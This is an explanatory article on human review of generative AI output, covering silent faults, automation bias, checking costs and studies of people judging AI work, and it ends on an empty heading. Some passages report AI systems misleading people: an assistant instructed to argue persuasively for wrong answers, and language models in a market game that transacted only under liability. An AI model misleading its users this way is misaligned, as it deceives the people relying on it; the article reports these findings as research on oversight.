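# Human review of generative AI in creative and technical work: when people can judge the output and when they cannot

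## What a human reviewer of AI output has to do

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request, usually one in ordinary language. People use it for posters, reports, translations, contracts and programs. It makes mistakes, and the usual protection is to have a person check the output before anyone relies on it. This works only if the reviewer can tell good output from bad, which depends on the kind of output, what the reviewer knows and what evidence is available.

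The common name for human review of AI output is "human in the loop". In the strict sense, the term means that a person must examine the output, and can change or reject it, before it takes effect. This reviewer may be the user who typed the request, an editor, an engineer or a hired specialist.

In the strict sense, a reviewer must examine the output and be able to stop it, which excludes many people who are called reviewers. An employee who sits beside a machine while it sends out letters does not examine them, and a manager with an "approve" button may examine the work but have no way to stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes mere observers and people who have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or the chance to raise objections that their workplace ignores. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*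 (Tate and Yang) likewise describes the human in the loop as someone who is responsible for reviewing the output and has the authority to overturn it. Laws such as the EU's AI Act now require human oversight of high-risk systems, but requiring a reviewer does not ensure that the reviewer can judge the output.

Suppose the owner of a kitchenware shop asks an AI system for a spring sale poster and a supply contract, in Portuguese, with a pottery in Portugal. Both look professional. The owner can judge most of what matters about the poster but cannot read Portuguese, so approving the contract would mean consenting to it without having examined it.

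### Visible and silent faults

A fault is any way in which the output fails to meet the request or the requirements of its use. A visible fault is one that a reviewer notices without searching, such as a six-fingered hand on a poster, a program crash or a click in a recording. A silent fault leaves the output looking, reading, sounding or running as if it were right. For example, a contract written in good Portuguese might bind a shop for five years when the owner asked for one year.

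Whether a fault is silent depends partly on who reviews the work. A Portuguese lawyer would notice the five-year term on a first reading. The poster can have silent faults too. Its picture might closely copy another firm's advertisement that the owner has never seen.

Good prose makes silent faults harder to find. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that language models, the systems behind chatbots, can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as true content, so users confuse polish with reliability. Clumsy wording in a human author's work is sometimes a sign that the thinking was careless too. Generated text seldom has that sign, and the shop owner could not recognize it in Portuguese anyway.

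### The four acts of review

A reviewer has to suspect what could be wrong, obtain evidence that would show it, read that evidence correctly, and correct or reject the output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw on the psychology of perception to reach a similar breakdown, in which signs of trouble must be available and the overseer must notice them, interpret them correctly and be able to intervene. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed programmers through such a sequence and saw that a review can fail at any of these points.

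Reviewers need to know what specifically to be suspicious of. "Check the dates, the prices and the shop's address" is a better instruction than "Check the poster" because the reviewer knows where to look. The owner can also draw up a fair list for the contract, since anyone who has bought stock before knows to worry about delivery dates, breakages and how long the deal lasts, but the list will not include what Portuguese law requires of such a contract.

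The two cases differ mostly in what happens when the owner looks for evidence. The price list is in a drawer, and comparing the poster with it takes a minute. For the contract, the evidence is the wording itself. The owner may feel reassured on seeing that the prices match the pottery's quotation, but they would match whether the contract ran for one year or five. A check that would give the same result with or without a fault provides no evidence about that fault, however carefully the reviewer does it.

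Then the reviewer has to read the evidence correctly. Suppose the owner puts the contract through a translation app and the words "automatic renewal" come up. The sign of the fault is now on the screen, and an owner who takes it for a convenience will sign all the same. (The translation is also a piece of machine output, with its own possible faults.)

A reviewer needs less knowledge to reject AI output than to correct it. The owner can correct the price on the poster, but cannot redraft the clause in the contract. The owner can refuse to sign a contract that looks doubtful, though a new version from the AI system would also need review.

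### What the reviewer needs

To do these things, a reviewer needs knowledge, access to evidence, time, and the authority to refuse. A reviewer who lacks any one of these fails in a different way. Some of the best-documented cases come from public offices that used older automated systems, where officials were in much the same position as a reviewer of generated work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces privacy rules in the EU's own institutions, collects several of these cases.

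A reviewer without enough knowledge tends to agree with the machine. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed them without critical evaluation. It is hard for an outsider to tell such agreement from a considered judgement.

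When reviewers cannot check the evidence, even attentive ones may fail to learn whether an AI is reliable. In a study by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered questions about science, logic and probability without being allowed to look anything up. They could discuss some of the questions with an AI assistant, which had been instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. The setting is harsher than most real reviews, because ordinary AI systems are not built to argue for falsehoods. But participants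 could question the assistant for up to five minutes on each problem, and these conversations did not show them whether it was accurate.

Reviewers who are short of time sign off on work without reading it. Checking AI output can take far longer than producing it. Tate and Yang describe staff who use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting. They estimate that the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and say that AI has roughly reversed this split. These percentages are impressions, since their evidence is a panel discussion with people from industry. But it is plausible that, as they report, reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go".

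If a reviewer has no authority over the output, it can take effect even after the reviewer finds a fault. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, set grades by algorithm, and its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the formula.

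The four needs do not include motive. Sterz and colleagues list "fitting intentions" among their conditions for effective oversight, along with the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, and control over one's own actions and attention. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to people on welfare between 2016 and 2019, shows why intentions matter. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to stop a bad one. But management set targets for volume, and many employees passed the notices on without proper review.

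The shop owner cannot review the contract without being able to read it, even with a free evening, no pressure from anyone, complete authority over what the shop signs, and the desire for a good contract.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer judges. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer identifies. If ten posters have faults and the owner picks out eight of them, the catch rate is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. If the owner sends back one of every ten good posters, the false-alarm rate is 10%.

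Neither number means much alone, because an owner who rejected every poster would have a perfect catch rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) therefore models checking tasks with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily they flag a problem.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers AI-generated assertions, which are lines in a program stating what must be true at that point. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. This is better than blind guessing, but it still let through about half of the faulty assertions. The programmers reported similar confidence whether the assertion was correct or incorrect, so they could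 not have used their confidence to decide which judgements to revisit.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It does harm when the reviewer could have checked the output but didn't, as when the owner sees that the poster looks finished and doesn't check it against the price list. Signing the Portuguese contract is at least partly a different failure, because the owner has so little usable evidence to check it against.

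*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. They tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these errors of omission. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments on the same screen contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Skitka calls these errors of commission.

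Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. An aid can improve overall accuracy and still leave people worse at catching its errors, which is what an organisation employs a reviewer to do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they already thought well of AI. The earlier research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

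People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct machine answers, a habit researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. A reviewer who has learned only to distrust the machine will make more of these errors.

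### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem is older than generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about automatically controlled industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

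Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. After a long spell of only watching, the same person may set the process swinging, and then cannot easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction is the cause. Mental skills also fade, because people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they build it up only by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators are likely to have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also noted a worry that later generations of operators would lack the skills that those then monitoring automated plants had learned by running plants by hand.

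She also saw a problem with monitoring. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task" because nobody can follow a fast computer's decisions as it makes them. This applies only partly to generated documents, since a lawyer can spend a whole afternoon checking a finished contract. Her argument about practice applies much more directly, because a designer who mostly approves generated posters draws fewer of them, and a lawyer who mostly reads generated contracts drafts fewer.

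Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", with visible faults, but the faults in generated work are often not visible on the surface. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators seldom have to step in and so get the least practice.

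## Deciding whether an output can be checked, and at what cost

The first step in setting up a review is to decide which faults in the output would matter in use, and whether a reviewer could find them with the knowledge, evidence and time available. If so, the output is checkable for that reviewer. Its checking cost is the time, skill and money needed to reach a sound verdict. A shop owner can check a sale poster in a few minutes. A Portuguese lawyer can check a Portuguese contract for the owner, whose checking cost is then the lawyer's fee.

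Checking something often takes less effort than making it, and people routinely judge products they could never build. But there are fairly predictable cases where checking takes as much effort as making, or more.

### Why checking is sometimes easier than making

Solving a sudoku is slow because the solver has to try many numbers, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about which tasks AI can learn, gives this as a standard case of work that is much easier to verify than to do. Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly verify that it works. However, a layperson can check only the visible parts, such as whether the photos load, and not whether the site stores passwords safely.

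Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Wei is writing about training AI, where a computer may run the same check a vast number of times, so not all of these properties matter to a person reviewing one document. But a human reviewer also needs an agreed standard, a quick test and a result that tracks quality. Checking the price on the poster meets all of these conditions. Judging whether the poster is attractive does not, because there is no agreed standard and two sensible reviewers may never settle the question.

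Preparation can make an output easier to check. A reviewer with the answer key can check a competition maths answer in a moment, and a programmer who already has thorough tests can run generated code against them instead of reading every line. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei's example is the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A reviewer could check most answers against a list of famous players, but one who relied on the list alone would wrongly reject a real player from a minor club.

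Other outputs are about as hard to check as to produce, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, since following someone else's code can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

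### Why checking is sometimes harder

Checking an output can be harder than producing it. In an extreme case from computer science, a customer asks for a program that eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and ends will do, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. The conjecture that P ≠ NP, which people often cite to argue that checking is easier, covers only problems that mathematicians picked out because their solutions are quick to check. It says roughly that some of those problems are hard to solve, and it doesn't imply that anything else a person might ask for is easy to check.

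In practice, the customer does not have to judge every possible program. If it is not obvious that a program will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, an editor who cannot follow a generated calculation can ask for the steps, and a manager can refuse a generated spreadsheet whose formulas nobody can trace. This works less well for silent faults, because the output already looks simple and correct. For example, a clear contract may be short because it leaves out the clause about breakages.

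In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Leike's main example is a large body of AI-written code, in which people are poor at finding all the bugs. If a second AI system points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, though, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. Leike also reports an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a language model, but calls the effect subtle so far.

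This is a strong argument about confirming a fault, but approving an output is a different job. A reviewer can check a reported bug by looking at one place in the code, whereas approval amounts to a claim about every place, including those nobody has flagged. Leike accepts that some problems may go unreported, and that proving a bug can require a test so complicated that it needs checking too. Leike also allows exceptions to the rule, such as signatures, since signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

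People disagree about how much the exceptions matter. Optimists point out that delegation has never required perfect checking, since journal referees and fraud investigators miss a lot and are still worth having. Sceptics answer that everyday experience is a biased sample, because people tend to delegate jobs whose results they can judge. They add that nobody notices a fault that nobody can recognise, so a reviewer who has never seen one has little evidence that such faults are rare. The best evidence would come from fields where faults are eventually discovered. In software security, for example, an attacker can prove that a weakness exists by using it, and a researcher could then count how many reviewers had approved the code.

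Both sides have a point, and which one matters more to a person setting up a review depends on how much harm a missed error would do. An error missed by a referee usually does little harm, while overlooking a clause in a five-year contract may do a great deal.

### Qualities that show before use, after use or never

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search quality, such as the colour of a coat, before buying. They can judge an experience quality, such as whether the coat keeps out the rain, only by using the product. They cannot judge a credence quality even after use. For example, a driver can tell that a repaired car runs again, but usually not whether it needed the new part.

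A single generated output can have all of these qualities. Suppose the shop owner generates a thirty-second video advertising a casserole dish, with music and a narrator who says the glaze contains no lead. Before publishing it, the owner can see whether the dish is the right shape, the cook's hands look normal and the price on screen is correct. These are search qualities, and review before use suits them well.

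Whether viewers watch to the end is an experience quality, and so is whether the music becomes unbearable on its fortieth play in the shop. The owner could guess at both, but it may be easier to show the video for a day and see what happens. That is reasonable when a failure is mild and reversible. The result can be hard to interpret, though, because sales may rise for reasons unrelated to the video.

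The claim about lead is a credence quality for the owner and for nearly every customer. A family could cook in the dish for ten years without learning whether it was true. The owner may likewise never learn whether the music copies a protected song unless the rights holder complains. The owner needs a laboratory report on the glaze and a search by someone who knows music rights for the soundtrack, because watching the video again would not help with either. With that evidence, a reviewer can judge both qualities before use, so the categories depend on the reviewer and the evidence as well as on the output.

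*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms buy and combine AI services, places much professional work in the hidden category. It argues that the correctness of AI-supported work may not be visible without an expert, "even after use", and that AI agents make work cheap to assemble without making the result equally cheap to defend. It adds that some outputs are hard to check only because nobody has yet paid for the tools to check them, and that these should become easier to check.

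An experiment on credence goods shows that customers can verify what they received without knowing whether it was what they needed. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, set up small markets in which each consumer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. An expensive treatment solved both problems and a cheap one solved only the small problem. In one version, consumers could verify which treatment they had received. In another, experts were liable and had to solve the problem. When people played both roles, liability made the markets more efficient and verifiability did not. When language models played both roles, no transaction succeeded without liability. The game gave experts a financial reason to cheat, which a drafting tool does not have. But the distinction still applies to review, because a person can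 confirm what a piece of work contains, such as the clauses in a contract, without knowing whether it contains what was needed.

### A model of making costs and checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the economic gap between making and checking work. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They define its cost to verify as the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a start-up investment. They argue that the delay matters even when the checking itself is quick, because the person who approves the work remains answerable until the outcome is known.

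A task is worth automating when the machine costs less than a person's wage. Its output is affordable to verify when checking it costs less than someone will pay. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether they pass both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
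| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The sale poster is in the safe zone. The Portuguese contract is in the risk zone unless the owner will pay for a lawyer. A hand-thrown pot belongs with the artisans, because a machine cannot easily make one and a customer can pick it up and inspect it. Keeping a difficult supplier friendly perhaps belongs in the last zone, because it is hard to automate and to assess.

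Catalini and colleagues do not expect firms to stop at the edge of the risk zone. A firm that gains from fast output and does not pay for its failures has a reason to skip the checking, so they expect the checking budget to shrink where liability is weak. Hiring better experts may not solve this either. An expert with twice the experience might check a document in half the time, but if that expert charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more. (The model also has automation removing the junior work in which future experts learn, a problem that belongs to the later section on keeping reviewers skilled.)

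They separate "easy" from "shaky" verification. Verification is easy when a person can confirm a result without understanding how the machine reached it, as with a mathematical proof, which software can sometimes check. It is shaky when people can produce something long before they can test it. For example, they note that chemists could synthesise thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

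Catalini and colleagues also use the model to argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted uses of generative AI because people can verify them in seconds. They give no data for this, and there are reasons to doubt that it is the full explanation.

People cannot check a chatbot's answer in seconds unless they already know the answer. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues could not tell from talking with the assistant whether it was reliable. An image takes seconds to check for looks and much longer to check for copying. Early users may have accepted both kinds of output because mistakes did them little harm. Wei's essay suggests another explanation, that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easy to verify. If so, people adopted the tools for tasks the tools did well, and ease of checking mattered mainly to developers, during training.

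Studies of adoption give the model mixed support. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with thirteen junior software developers, who decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. Deadlines and task complexity mattered less. One developer made an exception on a financial project and let AI write a business rule that the developer did not understand. The rule was wrong, and the team had to reverse operations after the client spotted the mistake. These findings fit the model well, but they come from a small group describing its own habits.

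*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) fits the model less well. It compared AI use with 35 features of work tasks, and found use highest where tasks called for generating ideas and lowest where they were procedural and predictable. A predictable procedure should be among the easiest things to check, because a reviewer can compare each step with the rule. A bad idea, however, is easy to discard. These findings are correlations, and ordinary software may already handle many of the procedural tasks, so they do not refute the model. They do suggest that adoption depends on how much harm a missed error would do, as well as on how hard the output is to check.

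*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This is consistent with the prediction that people will use AI output without verifying it, and weakens the claim that people adopt AI where checking is easy.

For anyone planning a review, the model's largest simplification is to treat a task as verifiable whenever the check fits the budget. Reviewers can spend the whole budget and still miss faults, as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did. The time until the truth emerges is also only a rough guide to how much effort a check takes, since a lawyer may spot a five-year term in a minute although the harm would take years to appear. The four zones are useful for sorting tasks but are little help in predicting how well a particular review will work.

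### How much time checking takes

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses "verification burden" to mean the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. Her article *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), on the Kansas Press Association's site, explains why checking can be hard even for someone who could have done the original task.

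One reason is that checking has no obvious end. A person writing a report can usually tell when it is finished, but a person checking it does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Any correction then needs checking too. Feigh also cites an analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. This probably makes generated work harder to check, because the reviewer has to find the guessed figure that someone who wrote the draft by hand would remember.

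The evidence on timing is less clear than the complaints. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The trial dates from July 2025, and coding tools have improved greatly since then. The 19% also covers the whole task, so it does not show how much of the delay came from checking. The trial is better evidence that people misjudge their own time savings. Similarly, *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2024 Google survey of about 39,000 professionals in which 75% felt more productive with AI, yet each 25% increase in AI adoption went with 1.5% less software delivered.

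Feigh says that such studies do not establish a universal "tax" on AI work and notes that other research has found real gains in office work. Press coverage has been less careful. Wilkins's (2026) article, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, ran under a headline claiming that errors erase any productivity gains. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* gives an even weaker figure, "perhaps 15 or more hours per week" of verifying and correcting, which it attributes to Sage, a software vendor.

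Workers' own accounts better show where the time goes. Developers in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) described replacing time spent writing code with cycles of prompting, verifying and fixing. Some said they spent longer on reviews because teammates had started to use AI, so the extra work fell to people who had not chosen the tool. *AI Debt*, a conceptual article, treats this as a common pattern, in which one person saves time by not checking and somebody else has to deal with the consequences later. In a poll of 1,150 American employees that Accounting Today describes, 40% had received polished but useless AI-generated work in the previous month, which a firm will count as a gain if it measures only the sender's time.

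People check output less when time is short. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied hackathons, events where teams build software against the clock. Under pressure, participants who preferred to review code in small pieces accepted larger pieces and examined them less. Some participants also could not judge output in fields they did not understand, and more time alone would not have helped them.

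Making output easier to check reduces the human effort a task requires, but it may not change how that effort grows with the size of the task. In the mathematical model in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, easier checking lowers the effort per unit of a task, but total effort still rises in proportion to the task's size as long as some of the task is new to the AI. For example, a test suite might halve the time needed to review a program, but even with the suite, a program ten times as long would take about ten times as long to review.

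### Working out whether a review pays

A rough calculation can bring these costs together. Suppose a firm needs many short reports and can either write them by hand or generate and review them. The average cost of each generated report, in minutes, is:

**g + v + [pd + (1 − p)f]r + p(1 − d)L**

The average cost of each handwritten report is:

**m + eL**

The symbols have these meanings:

- **g** is the time needed to request and receive a generated report.
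- **v** is the time the reviewer spends on it.
- **p** is the share of generated reports that have a fault.
- **d** is the reviewer's catch rate.
- **f** is the reviewer's false-alarm rate.
- **r** is the time needed to redo or correct a report that the reviewer rejects.
- **L** is the loss from one fault that gets through, converted into minutes.
- **m** is the time needed to write the report by hand.
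- **e** is the chance that a handwritten report has a fault that gets through.

The part in square brackets is the share of reports the reviewer sends back, rightly or wrongly. The last part of the first formula is the share of reports with a missed fault, multiplied by the loss from each.

For example, suppose reviewer A catches 57% of faulty reports and spends 11 minutes on each report, while reviewer B catches 17% and spends 6 minutes. The catch rates come from research described in the later section on code, reports and legal papers. The other inputs are invented for illustration: p = 0.2, f = 0.05, g = 2, r = 15, m = 45 and e = 0.03.

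Out of 100 generated reports, 20 have a fault. Reviewer A catches 11.4 of them on average and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 sound ones. Redoing those 15.4 reports takes 231 minutes, or about 2.3 minutes for each of the 100. Adding 2 minutes for generation and 11 for review gives 15.3 minutes per report, not counting any loss from the 8.6 faults reviewer A misses. For reviewer B, the same calculation gives 9.1 minutes per report and 16.6 missed faults. The full totals depend on how much loss each missed fault causes.

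| Method | Minutes per report if a missed fault costs 30 | Minutes per report if a missed fault costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with reviewer A | 18 | 101 |
| AI with reviewer B | 14 | 175 |
| AI with no review | 8 | 202 |
| Writing by hand | 46 | 75 |

If a missed fault wastes half an hour, the quick and careless reviewer looks like the better choice, and skipping review takes even less time. If a missed fault wastes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, writing by hand takes the least time. Writing by hand becomes faster than using reviewer A once a missed fault wastes more than about 530 minutes, and faster than using reviewer B at about 264.

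With these inputs, reviewer B is never the best option, though a firm that compared only minutes per review would choose B. Reviewer B is 5 minutes faster than reviewer A but catches so little that the review seldom saves more time than it takes. Skipping the review takes the least time overall when a missed fault wastes less than about 117 minutes. Between about 117 and 530 minutes, using reviewer A takes the least time, and above that, doing the work by hand does.

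The result depends heavily on the invented numbers, so anyone using the formula should vary them. If reviewer A's time costs twice as much as everyone else's, the 11 minutes count as 22, and hand work becomes cheaper once a missed fault wastes about 334 minutes, instead of 530. A better AI system would shift the result towards AI. If only 5% of generated reports had faults, AI with reviewer A would let through fewer faults than hand work, and would be cheaper however much time a missed fault wasted. That assumes the catch rate stays at 57%, but it might fall. Feigh points out that airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, and the same may be true of faults that become rare.

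The formula also uses the same L for every missed fault, although L is very different for a misspelt name and a wrong dose. It makes sense to run the calculation separately for each serious kind of fault, using the catch rate for that kind, since a reviewer who catches nearly every spelling mistake may miss nearly all wrong doses.

The comparison must also change when the user could not do the work by hand. The 45 minutes no longer apply, because no amount of the user's time would produce the report. The alternatives are to hire a specialist or go without. If the user would hire a specialist, m becomes the fee and the waiting time, converted into minutes. If the user would go without, the value of what they would lose replaces the whole hand-work formula.

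The user's catch rate probably changes as well, since someone who cannot do the work often cannot recognise its silent faults. Suppose the shop owner spends 6 minutes looking over each generated contract and catches none of the legal faults. With the other inputs as before, the expected total is 8.6 minutes plus 20% of the loss from a missed fault, compared with 2 minutes plus the same 20% for no review, so the review adds 6.6 minutes and prevents nothing. If a lawyer's fee for drafting the contract equals 300 minutes of the owner's time, and 3% of the lawyer's contracts have a fault, hiring the lawyer gives a lower total once the loss from a missed fault exceeds about 1,700 minutes, or roughly three and a half working days, and the loss from a bad five-year contract could easily be larger than that.

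The formula also assumes that 15 minutes of rework turns a rejected report into a sound one. This assumption does not hold for an owner who cannot read the replacement contract either.

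## Choosing a person who can judge the output

The person who requests an AI output is often the only one who reviews it. The shop owner can review the poster but not the Portuguese contract, because reviewing the contract requires the knowledge that the owner lacked and used AI to replace. People who know little about a subject have the most to gain from AI's help, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

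The second decision in setting up a review is who should do it. This may be the user, but there are good reasons not to assume so.

### People need help most where they can check least

*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 researchers in the United States whose projects took them outside their main field. One was a machine-learning specialist working on viruses, and another studied operations management and needed labour economics. The participants used ChatGPT in their own work for one to two weeks in 2025, both as an ordinary chatbot and in Deep Research mode, which searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. They logged what they wanted from the AI and what they got, then each gave an hour-long interview.

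Twelve of the 15 participants rated their confidence in their main field at 8 or more out of 10, but only four did so for their second field. The difficulty participants mentioned most was finding their way around unfamiliar knowledge, usually in the second field. The operations researcher found little new in what the AI produced about operations, but said that on labour economics it was "also educating me". The machine-learning specialist admitted to being "not a good verifier of the area" in virology. Participants examined the output more critically in their main fields. Hayati and colleagues call this an "expertise paradox".

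The study is small, and participants rated only whether the AI had helped them. Nobody checked whether its answers were correct, so the study shows where these researchers felt able to judge, but not how many faults they missed.

Workers in small businesses sometimes use generative AI in fields they don't know well enough to check its output. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. All of them used generative AI at work at least three times a week. A partner in a contracting and supplies firm had used AI while helping to write a proposal in a field where the partner had "no deep experience or understanding", and believed that AI had made the contribution better than many experienced people could have managed. A trainer in the power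 industry warned against using AI outside your own expertise, because "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

A person who doesn't know the field can't tell a sound contribution from one that only reads well. The partner's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the proposal was sound, though the partner may have been right about it.

A law firm in the same study had a better arrangement. One of its partners told colleagues to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the statutes and parliamentary reports. The firm's librarian checked with the official gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed the law. The lawyers could therefore leave tracking amendments to the librarian, who did not have to judge the legal argument. An output with several kinds of fault may need several reviewers, each looking for the faults they know how to find.

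Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, gave 30 students short texts about eight public issues, four of which involved chemistry. The half without a background in chemical or environmental engineering had trouble reasoning about the chemistry, so they relied on the texts' conclusions and tended to keep their initial opinions. The experimenters had fact-checked every text, so the study didn't test whether students could catch errors. But neither habit would help a reviewer catch one. A reviewer who relies on a text's conclusion could accept a wrong one, and an opinion formed before reading the text isn't evidence of whether the text is correct.

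### Consultants on both sides of the "jagged frontier"

In addition to the interviews about how people felt, two large field experiments measured what happened when people used AI advice. In both experiments, some people ended up worse off.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It was released as a working paper in September 2023, and the final version appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. The title refers to the uneven abilities of AI, which may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

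The experimenters randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. About half of them, 385 people, worked on up to 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Human graders gave the answers from the two groups with AI average scores of 5.7 and 5.9 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the group without AI.

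The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to answer incorrectly when given the whole exercise. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the instructional material.

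The experimenters designed this single task to make the AI fail, and the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than current systems. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of how often people go wrong with AI today. But the drop does show that knowledge of the field is not enough to judge the output. The consultants were randomly assigned to work with or without the AI, so the groups with it would probably also have scored about 84% on their own. They had the same files and similar skills, yet a good many of them gave a wrong answer when they would otherwise have given the right one.

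Consultants who used GPT-4 also spent less time on the task. They took about 31 minutes on average, or 26 if they also had the instructional material, compared with 38 for consultants without AI. The shorter times are more consistent with automation bias than with ignorance.

Separate graders, who did not know the right answer, scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. AI raised these scores even for consultants who had chosen the wrong brand, by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points out of ten. A reviewer who judged the reports by the quality of the argument, without going back to the interview notes, would have been more impressed by wrong answers produced with AI help than by those produced without it.

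### Advice for entrepreneurs in Kenya

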